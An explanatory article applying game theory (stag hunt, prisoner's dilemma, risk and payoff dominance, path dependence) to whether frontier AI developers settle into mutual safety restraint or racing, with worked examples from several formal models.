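# Equilibrium selection and path dependence in AI developers' races and safety norms

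## What do equilibrium selection and path dependence mean in a race between AI developers?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some games have more than one stable outcome, and equilibrium selection is the question of which one the players reach. Path dependence means that the long-run outcome depends on early events as well as payoffs, so two groups with identical incentives can end up in different places because they began differently. For companies building advanced AI, the best choice between caution and speed may depend on what each expects its rivals to do. If so, the industry could settle into general caution or a general race, and either state could sustain itself.

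### The developers and their two choices

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The group is small, but its boundary is unclear. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its best-known signatories work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, with a few at smaller firms such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. The lead shifts among these developers. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. With rivals this close, a company that slows down may fall behind.

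Restraint here means slowing or withholding development until safety work is done, and racing means developing at full speed. One familiar form of restraint is testing before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside testers whose findings feed into the decision to deploy a model. *Coordinated Pausing* describes another form, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, stop work when a test finds them, and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

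A developer can also let outside evaluators into its offices and systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and two months later he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that work with them had begun. OpenAI then signed agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. How much such an agreement restrains a developer depends on its terms. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds and choose which staff Apollo may question, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI.

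Restraint therefore comes in degrees, and rivals cannot always see how much of it a company practises. It also does not have to mean stopping entirely. Amodei writes that his proposal would not halt model training. A model with only two choices, restrain or race, leaves out these details, but it shows clearly how expectations can decide the result.

### A game with two equilibria

The table shows a game between two developers who choose at the same time. Each cell lists the row developer's payoff first and its rival's second.

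| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Each combines profit, market position and the danger of an accident, and higher is better. If both developers show restraint, neither falls behind and both sell safer products, so each gets 4. If both race, they are again level but run greater risks, so each gets 2. A developer that shows restraint alone loses the market and still faces the danger from its rival's product, so it gets 0. The rival gets 3 because it wins the market, which we assume is worth less to it than a shared market with safe products. The analysis depends heavily on this last assumption, as will become clear when it changes.

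A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two, one where both developers restrain and one where both race. If both restrain, a developer that switched to racing would go from 4 to 3. If both race, a developer that switched to restraint would go from 2 to 0. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the restrainer would go from 0 to 2 by racing and the racer would go from 3 to 4 by restraining. Game theorists call the two equilibria pure because neither player chooses at random.

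This game is the stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) define the game by the order of its payoffs. A hunter does best when both hunt the stag, which beats both hunting hares and hunting a hare while the partner hunts the stag. Both hunting hares is in turn better than hunting the stag alone. For AI developers, restraint corresponds to hunting the stag and racing to hunting a hare. Writers on the stag hunt often call hunting a hare the "safe" choice because it yields something whatever the partner does, but that label is misleading for AI because it would apply to racing.

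### How sure must a developer be of its rival?

Suppose a developer thinks that its rival will restrain with probability p. Restraint then pays 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is 4p on average. Racing pays 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which is 3p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal when

4p = 3p + 2(1 − p)

The right-hand side simplifies to p + 2, so 3p = 2 and p = 2/3. A developer that gives its rival more than a two-thirds chance of restraining does better to restrain, and one that gives it less does better to race. This two-thirds is the threshold share. (If both developers chose at random and restrained exactly two-thirds of the time, neither could gain by changing, so there is a third, mixed equilibrium. It is fragile, because the slightest shift in belief makes one choice strictly better.)

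With this threshold, two ways of ranking the equilibria give different answers. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that is better for every player than any other. Here it is restraint, which gives each developer 4, while racing gives each 2. The risk-dominant equilibrium, in a symmetric game with two choices, is the one whose choice is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. At p = 1/2, restraint has an expected payoff of 2 and racing 2.5, so racing is risk-dominant. Both developers would prefer to end up in restraint, but a developer with no idea what its rival will do should race.

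Dal Bó and colleagues measure the same thing from the other side, as the largest chance of the partner hunting hare at which hunting stag is still the best reply. In the AI example, the figure for restraint is one-third. Dal Bó and colleagues also give two games that have the same equilibria but very different figures. In both, two stag hunters get 1 each, two hare hunters get 0 each, and a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets −1. In the first game, a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare also gets −1, and hunting stag remains the best reply until the chance of the partner hunting hare reaches two-thirds. In the second, that stag hunter gets −100, and a chance of about 2 per cent is enough to make hunting hare the better reply.

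These outcomes depend on strategic complementarity, which means that a choice becomes more attractive as more of the other players make it. In the AI example, the advantage of restraint over racing is 4p − (p + 2), or 3p − 2. It rises from −2 when the rival is sure to race to +1 when the rival is sure to restrain. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives and a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Complementarity would let either race reinforce itself.

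### Ten developers, and where they start

With more developers, the starting point begins to matter. Suppose there are ten, and each one's payoff is the average of its payoffs from the two-player game against each of the other nine. If k of those nine choose restraint, a developer gets 4k/9 from restraint and (k + 18)/9 from racing.

| Others who restrain (of nine) | Restraint pays | Racing pays |
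|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 3.11 | 2.78 |
| 8 | 3.56 | 2.89 |

The break-even point is six of nine, the same two-thirds as before. Suppose that in each round, every developer assumes the others will repeat their choices from the last round and picks the option with the higher payoff on that assumption. If the two payoffs are equal, it keeps its current choice.

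If eight developers start by restraining and two by racing, each of the eight sees seven others restrain. Its payoff is 3.11 from restraint and 2.78 from racing, so it continues to restrain. Each of the two racers sees eight others restrain and does better by joining them. In the next round all ten restrain, and none has a reason to switch. If five start by restraining and five by racing, each restrainer sees four others restrain and switches to racing, which raises its payoff from 1.78 to 2.44. Each racer sees five others restrain and keeps racing. In the next round all ten race, and again none has a reason to switch.

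Restraint is the best choice when at least seven of the ten developers restrain. If seven restrain, each of them sees six others doing so and has no reason to change, while the three racers see seven and switch to restraint. If six restrain, each of them sees only five others doing so and starts racing, while the four racers have no reason to change.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process of adjustment ends at a given equilibrium. In the example, the basin of restraint contains the starting points where seven to ten developers restrain, and the basin of racing contains those where six or fewer do. Economists who study the two-player game, including Dal Bó and colleagues, use "size of the basin" for the one-third worked out above, which is the same idea applied to beliefs instead of head counts. The example also shows path dependence in its simplest form.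 The two histories have the same payoffs and rule of adjustment, but they end in opposite outcomes because the developers' first choices differed. If two of the eight early restrainers had raced instead, that group would also have ended in a race.

The number of developers that must start out restrained for restraint to take hold depends on how developers adjust their behaviour as well as on the payoffs. If developers copy whichever group is earning more instead of working out a best reply, seven restrainers are too few. The restrainers earn 2.67 each and the racers 2.78, so developers drift towards racing, whereas best replies would have led to restraint from the same start. Copying leads to restraint only if at least eight start out restrained. The difference between learning rules can be far larger in other games. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* cites work by Golman and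 Page (2008) in which, in extreme cases, an equilibrium's basin of attraction is arbitrarily small under one learning rule and arbitrarily large under another. Any prediction about whether early restraint will last therefore depends on an assumption about how developers learn.

### One payoff away from the prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game. Raising the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5, with the other payoffs unchanged, produces it. If the rival restrains, a developer now gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is best whatever the rival does, so both racing is the only equilibrium and there is none to select, though both developers would still prefer 4 each to 2 each. The threshold equation becomes 4p = 5p + 2(1 − p), which gives p = 2, an impossible probability.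 Ten developers who all began by restraining would all be racing one round later, so their first moves would not affect the outcome.

There is still complementarity, since the advantage of restraint rises with p, from −2 to −1, but it never gets above zero. Two stable outcomes exist only if the others' restraint matters enough to reverse a developer's choice, which depends on whether a lone racer gets less than the 4 it would get from joint restraint.

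The analysis so far assumes a prisoner's dilemma played once. But developers interact repeatedly, and a company that races today may be worse off later when its rivals respond. Dal Bó and colleagues note that an indefinitely repeated game of cooperation, suitably simplified, can reduce to a stag hunt in which each player chooses a strategy for the whole sequence of rounds.

Insiders' accounts of the pressure they are under do not settle which game they are in. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That is true in both games, because a developer that restrains itself alone gets 0 when it could have had 2. The games differ in how a developer would act if it were confident that its rivals had slowed down, which the statement does not address. Formal models do not settle the question either. *Cooperating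 against Catastrophe* (2026) compares a profile of mutual pacing with an equilibrium of unrestrained racing, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a game between always-safe and always-unsafe developers and finds two equilibria only over a middle range of risk.

### Norms, habits and laws

A safety norm is a pattern of precaution that developers follow because they expect the others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) traces this view to philosophers who treat norms as equilibria of games, sustained by self-fulfilling expectations. A habit doesn't depend on such expectations. People brush their teeth in the morning, to use the encyclopedia's example, whether or not they expect others to. Similarly, a developer that ran a test before every release only because its engineers always had would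 keep running it after every rival had stopped.

*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri 2014) describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule that the state establishes, with formal penalties for breaking it. Such penalties can make expectations irrelevant. In the two-player example, a fine of 3 on every racer would cut the payoffs of racing to 0 and −1, and restraint would then be best whatever the rival did. *Coordinated Pausing* covers the range between norm and law, from wholly voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses that the law requires. Legislators can amend a law, but there is no simple way to change a norm on purpose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing the philosopher Ryan Muldoon.

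Bicchieri's definition of a social norm is stricter than the definition of a safety norm. She says people follow a social norm when they expect others to comply and also believe that others think they ought to. People follow a moral norm, by contrast, regardless of what others do. For example, "nobody else pays" is an acceptable reason for not paying one's dues, but "everyone else does it" is not an acceptable reason for cruelty. A developer that would show restraint even if every rival raced is following a moral norm in this sense, so the threshold share doesn't affect its decision.

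Racing can also be a norm, and it can last even if it is unpopular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey by Dawes (1972) in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The ten developers could be in a similar position. All of them would show restraint if they could count on the rest, but each expects only about half of the others to do so, which is less than the two-thirds needed. So all ten race, and the next year each has new evidence that the others are racers.

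The outcome then depends on where developers' expectations come from and how hard they are to change. One question is which outcome a group will reach when one is better for every developer and the other is less risky for a developer that doesn't know what its rivals will do. Another is whether, once the first few choices have pushed the group toward one outcome, later events can still move it to the other.

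## Does the AI race have more than one stable outcome?

Early choices can affect which stable outcome the race reaches only if it has more than one. The stag hunt has two because of its assumed payoffs. Several theorists have instead modelled the race from more basic quantities, such as the chance of a disaster, the speed a developer gains by cutting corners and the value of finishing first. Some of their models have one equilibrium and others have two, and a modest change in the danger, or in what developers can see of each other, can switch a model between one and two.

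### A race with a single resting point

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins with a working AI, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

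Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

se/µ = 1/n

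which gives s = µ/(en), or total safety if µ is at least en.

There is only one such balance point. If all the teams are safer than this, each gains by cutting its precautions, and if all are less safe, each gains by adding some. In an example with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's last choice. If both start with total safety, their safety levels fall from 1 to 0.82, 0.70 and 0.62, and approach 0.5. If both start with no precautions, the levels rise to 0.33, 0.44 and 0.48, and approach the same 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team keeps cutting its precautions until it reaches the equilibrium. In this example, teams that start below the equilibrium also move towards it, so history affects only how long they take to get there.

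The example has strategic complementarity, since a team takes more precautions when its rival does. But each team responds less than one for one, so a difference in starting points shrinks with every round. The race could have two stable outcomes only if teams responded more strongly to each other.

The level of danger at the equilibrium still varies a great deal. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

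| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

More teams generally increase the danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning anyway and so has less to lose by adding risk. Information also increases it, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk, since it will probably lose otherwise. When every capability is public, the strongest team wins, but it has to guard against the runner-up. A runner-up that trails by Δ can overtake a leader with safety s only by going below s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The leader is secure only if s is at most Δ/e, so in a close race it drops nearly all its precautions. Extra teams reduce the danger in one case, when teams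 know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

In a more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the danger also depends on where an equilibrium lies and what moves it. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed, and beyond a critical number the firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a firm that stays out suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. According to the same summary, one firm's credible commitment to caution should make its rivals slow down too. This is complementarity again, but it doesn't by itself create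 a second equilibrium. In such a race, restraint would last only as long as the conditions that support it, such as fewer firms or a binding commitment.

### When either kind of conduct can sustain itself

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a starker choice, between safe and unsafe development. Development takes W rounds. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and works v times as fast as a safe one, with v above 1. Whoever finishes a round first earns a benefit b, and whoever finishes the last round first earns a prize B. Developers who finish together share these rewards. An unsafe developer may lose everything it has earned to a setback. The probability is p if it was unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if it was unsafe in only some. In each round, someone may also discover the unsafe conduct, and the developer then loses that round's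 payoff.

The model has three strategies. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy what its rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues calculate how common each strategy is in the long run in a population of developers (100 in their main examples), rather than which strategy a rational developer would choose. The developers race in pairs, tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally make mistakes or try something new.

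When the prize is large and close, developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe once p exceeds 1 − 1/v, but safe conduct spreads only once p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe conduct makes a developer 50 per cent faster (v = 1.5), these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe conduct spreads and developers earn more from it. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe conduct still spreads, even though developers would all earn more by being safe. Above 0.78, safe conduct spreads without regulation.

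Both thresholds follow from counting only the prize, with payoffs per round measured in units of B/W. Each developer gets 1/2 if both are safe and v(1 − p)/2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it gets v(1 − p) and the other gets nothing. The lower threshold is where two safe developers and two unsafe ones get the same payoff. The upper threshold determines whether safe or unsafe development is risk-dominant.

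Suppose each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. With these payoffs, both being unsafe is a Nash equilibrium at any p below 1, because a developer that switches to safety alone gets nothing. Both being safe is also an equilibrium when 1/2 is at least v(1 − p), which means p is at least 0.67 when v = 1.5. The middle zone is therefore a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67, where both being unsafe is the only equilibrium, and a stag hunt from 0.67 to 0.78, where both outcomes are equilibria but the unsafe one is risk-dominant.

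If the prize is very far off, the earnings from each round outweigh it, and safe and conditional strategies do better than unsafe ones even at moderate risk. Han and colleagues find conditions in which developers are so cautious that encouraging them to take risks would raise total benefits.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* calculates the equilibria of a shorter race of the same family, which experimenters later gave to human players. If developers never vary their conduct, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below 0.515, and for both to be safe when it is above 0.921. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria. At a maximum risk of 0.6, two safe developers expect payoffs of 59 each, and two unsafe ones expect 27 each. If only one is safe, it expects 5 and its rival expects 49. At this risk, a developer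 should be safe if it thinks its rival is at least 68 per cent likely to be safe, which is close to the two-thirds threshold in the running example.

The order of these payoffs is hard to see from a single round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same race, in which unsafe conduct earns a higher payoff in each round whatever the rival does. But the risk accumulates, and at the end it can wipe out the developer's whole payoff, including the prize. Someone who watched only one round would conclude that racing is always best, although the race as a whole can have two equilibria.

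An obvious objection to the model of Han and colleagues is that it replaces strategic choice with a process of selection. The model has a hundred players who copy whoever earned more last time, whereas frontier developers are few, plan ahead and can talk to one another. A company also can't learn much from a rival's success if the rival avoided disaster only by luck.

The authors defend modelling in general by arguing that data on the race are hard to get. They can also reply that their thresholds depend more on the payoffs than on the details of copying, and that the conditional strategy lets developers respond to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers further support with a calculation that assumes only that each developer picks its best strategy and still has two equilibria over a middle range of risk. The objection therefore doesn't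 rule out two outcomes. The prediction that unsafe conduct wins between 0.67 and 0.78 is less secure, because it relies on copying and random errors continuing for a very long time, and a few deliberate players might stay where they started.

### Pacing a frontier that can outrun safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, answers the objection because its two firms look ahead and respond to each other. Amodei's essay of the same month prompted the paper. At every moment each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a hazard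 rate λ (a probability per unit of time) and permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rate may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold.

A firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βA′), where α > β > 0. The firm's profit therefore rises more from its own progress than it falls from equal progress by its rival. The firm discounts future profit at rate r.

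In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to draw level, and the leader plays its best response, which may mean going further before it waits. In both profiles, firms' choices depend only on current capabilities and the current threshold. An equilibrium in such strategies is called Markov perfect, and in it firms do not punish past conduct as such.

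Take a case in which r = 0.30, α − β = 0.20 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Two level firms stand exactly at the threshold, each with a current profit of 1. If they pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 and nothing ever goes wrong, so the value to each is

1/(0.30 − 0.10) = 5

If the firms all race, profits grow at 0.20, but each firm must add the hazard of disaster, λ, to its discount rate of 0.30. Racing is then worth 1/(0.30 + λ − 0.20), or 1/(0.10 + λ), to each firm. This is 6.67 at a hazard of 0.05, 5 at 0.10 and 4 at 0.15, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing once the hazard exceeds 0.10.

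That comparison is between both firms pacing and both firms racing, like the 4 and the 2 in the stag hunt. The same ranking holds in a prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't show which outcomes are equilibria. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If two evenly matched firms are racing and one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the danger is unchanged and the slower firm has only lost ground.

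The paper's theorem gives two cutoffs for the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard is λ.

| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | No permanent pacing from a level start at the threshold |
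| Between the cutoffs, or equal to either | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the 0.10 just found. The upper cutoff depends on α itself, so the difference α − β = 0.20 doesn't determine it. If α = 0.40 and β = 0.20, both profiles are equilibria for hazards from 0.10 to 0.20. If α = 1.00 and β = 0.80, both are equilibria for hazards from 0.10 to 0.50.

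A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival also slows, the firm regains (1 − g)β, because the rival's progress reduces its profits more slowly. The range of hazards in which both outcomes are possible is therefore exactly (1 − g)β wide. Expectations matter over a wider range when each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits.

One of the paper's examples shows how small the disadvantage of unilateral restraint can be. A firm with a slight lead slows until its rival draws level, but the rival then keeps racing. The firm gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make racing the better reply.

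Above the upper cutoff, the theorem rules out firms racing in every situation, but it does not prove that every equilibrium is safe. Below the lower cutoff, it rules out permanent pacing when firms start level at the threshold. The stronger result, that racing is then the only possible outcome, requires heavier discounting than in this example. With α = 0.40 and β = 0.20, r + λ would have to exceed 1.

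Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example with α = 0.40, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.10. At a hazard of 0.15, the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium, and at a hazard of 0.08, pacing becomes possible. A higher hazard also favours pacing, so firms may find restraint easier to sustain when the technology is more dangerous. However, when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can still be an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

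The starting position matters too, even for firms that follow the pacing profile. At a hazard of 0.15 in the example, firms with equal capability will pause and wait for safety if they are less than about 0.5 units above the threshold. If they are further above it, the lost growth and continued danger outweigh the benefit of waiting, and they race permanently. Early racing can therefore prevent a pause by firms that would have paused at a lower capability.

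The theorem shows that racing and pacing can each sustain itself for hazards between the cutoffs. It doesn't show which is more likely, because that depends on each firm's beliefs about its rival, which the model takes as given.

### What firms can see of each other

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, a company may use a new AI system internally for some time before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a lag L between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability generates neither profit nor danger and stays hidden, so a firm that breaks away from pacing can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

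Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last at any lag. In the middle range, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, pacing can last only if the lag does not exceed a critical length. In the worked example with α = 0.40, the critical lag is about 3.1 units of time at a hazard of 0.15 and about 0.5 at a hazard of 0.11. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag. But when progress is hidden, joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag, however high the hazard, even in the region where open progress had ruled it out. The paper suggests that evaluators inside a company, such as METR, could help by revealing capabilities before deployment.

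The problem of equilibrium selection can disappear when firms can see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot resume development once they stop. When the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, which the paper describes as a problem of "coordination, not competition". But if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they never continue past the point where stopping together makes sense, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

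The same thing would happen in the stag hunt if one developer moved first and its rival could see the move. Once the first developer had committed to restraint, the rival would get 4 from restraint and 3 from racing, so it would choose restraint too. The stag hunt has two equilibria because its players choose at the same time, or can't rely on what they see. The commitment also has to be permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument fails if a firm can stop and later resume, as real developers can.

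With the illustrative numbers in *Racing to Ruin*, racing forever again becomes an equilibrium, alongside stopping, when a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. Doubts about the rival's rationality are more harmful. If each firm fears that the other may be of a type that never stops, the equilibria can depend on how likely it thinks the other is to be rational. When that probability is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When it is higher, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. When it is higher still, rational firms are unlikely to race forever. For an average delay of two units, the middle range is roughly 9 to 17 per cent.

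Faster news of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help. Suppose each firm gives its rival about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the two can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race, because each firm loses little by waiting to check that the other has stopped, and so neither stops. A firm would benefit from stopping first only if news were faster still. Like Armstrong and colleagues, the paper gives a case in which more information makes matters worse, though here the information is about whether a rival has stopped, not how capable it is.

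### The prisoner's dilemma reading

Many people think AI developers don't have the choice between stable outcomes that these models describe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes their argument, which it sums up as "if we don't build it, then they will". That argument describes the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, which has only one equilibrium, so there is no other equilibrium that history could lead to.

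Whether the AI race has more than one stable outcome depends mainly on what a lone racer gets. If the first company to build a very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, a lone racer may well get more than it would from shared restraint. But it also takes most of the risk of its own haste. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models states choosing to race or pause, allows for the possibility that the costs of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceed the benefits of winning, in which case winning alone is not worthwhile.

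In the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with prizes and speeds held fixed, developers face a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is between about 0.13 and 0.515, and a coordination game when it is between 0.515 and 0.921. Two people who disagree about which game AI developers are playing may therefore disagree only about how likely a disaster is.

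Developers' statements are weak evidence about whether the race has more than one stable outcome. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." That answer fits a stag hunt, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, where a player would still prefer a pause by everyone to a race by everyone, and might sincerely advocate one while planning to race if the others stopped. Amodei agreed with Hassabis and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Enforcement is essential in a prisoner's dilemma, but believable assurances would be enough in a stag hunt.

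Even if each round of the race is a prisoner's dilemma, repetition can restore a second outcome. Suppose two developers play it over and over, with 5 for a lone racer, 4 each for joint restraint, 2 each for joint racing and 0 for lone restraint. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor is low for an impatient developer, and also for one that expects the race to end soon. Each developer restrains itself as long as the other has always done so, and races forever after the first lapse. Lasting restraint is worth 4/(1 − δ). Breaking it gives 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

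4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For the same reason, racing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the developers are.

The choice between the two strategies is itself a stag hunt, as the first section mentioned. At δ = 1/2, the row developer's total payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains under the threat | Rival always races |
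|---|---|---|
| Restrain under the threat | 8 | 2 |
| Always race | 7 | 4 |

A developer should choose restraint if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so too, the same threshold as in the running example. The threshold falls as developers become more patient, to one-half at δ = 0.6 and 0.22 at δ = 0.8.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar result for its continuous race. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of permanent racing sustains pacing if and only if each firm always values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing. Memory of past conduct can also add outcomes besides joint pacing and joint racing. Under some conditions, both firms earn more by taking turns to advance than by pacing.

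The threat of punishment is weaker if one round can decide the race. Suppose a lone racer has a chance q of pulling ahead for good and earning 5 in every later round, and otherwise faces the usual punishment. Restraint then requires δ to be at least 1/(3(1 − q)). If q is one-half, δ must be at least two-thirds, and if q is two-thirds or more, no amount of patience is enough. Similarly, in the model of Han and colleagues, when the prize is large and can be won soon, developers who respond to unsafe conduct in kind need the same level of risk to prevail as developers who are always safe, so being able to retaliate gives them no advantage.

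Hidden progress gives a racer more rounds with a payoff of 5 before the punishment begins. If its rival notices only after two rounds, δ has to be at least 0.58, and if it takes four rounds, at least 0.76. A short horizon makes restraint even harder to sustain. If everyone knows which round is the last, racing is best in that round because no punishment can follow. The threat of punishment then has no force in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end does less damage, but it still lowers δ. A developer that would value next year's profits at 0.9 of this year's, but sees a two-in-three chance that the race will be over by then, has a δ of 0.30. It will race even if it fully expects its rival to show restraint and to retaliate against racing.

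## Which outcome do theories of equilibrium selection predict?

When restraint and racing are both self-sustaining, the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other. Theories of equilibrium selection try to derive those expectations from the payoffs alone. Most predict racing in the running example, but critics have shown that some of these predictions depend on detailed assumptions about what players know or how they make mistakes.

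### Payoff dominance against risk dominance

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out a theory meant to select exactly one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's mathematical structure and ignoring the context in which it arises. This requirement excludes path dependence, because the theory must select the same equilibrium for two industries with the same payoffs, whatever their pasts.

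When payoff dominance and risk dominance disagree, as they do in the running example, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, reasoning that rational players can count on each other's rationality. On this view, if both developers know that joint restraint gives each of them 4 and joint racing only 2, neither has reason to expect the worse outcome. Dal Bó and colleagues note that Luce and Raiffa in 1957 and Schelling in 1960 had also expected players to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

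This argument assumes that the developers already trust each other. A developer should race unless it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will show restraint, so one that is 60 per cent sure should still race. Talking beforehand may not help. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk before such a game cannot create trust where none exists. Even a developer that plans to race would promise restraint, because it gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and only 2 if its rival races.

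For players who are unsure what the others will do, Harsanyi and Selten compare how much each player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A developer loses 4 − 3 = 1 by leaving joint restraint and 2 − 0 = 2 by leaving joint racing. Multiplying the two developers' losses gives 1 for restraint and 4 for racing. The equilibrium with the larger product, here joint racing, is risk-dominant. Racing also ranks higher if each developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both developers should then race in four-ninths of cases and both should restrain in one-ninth. In the other four-ninths, one should restrain and the other should race.

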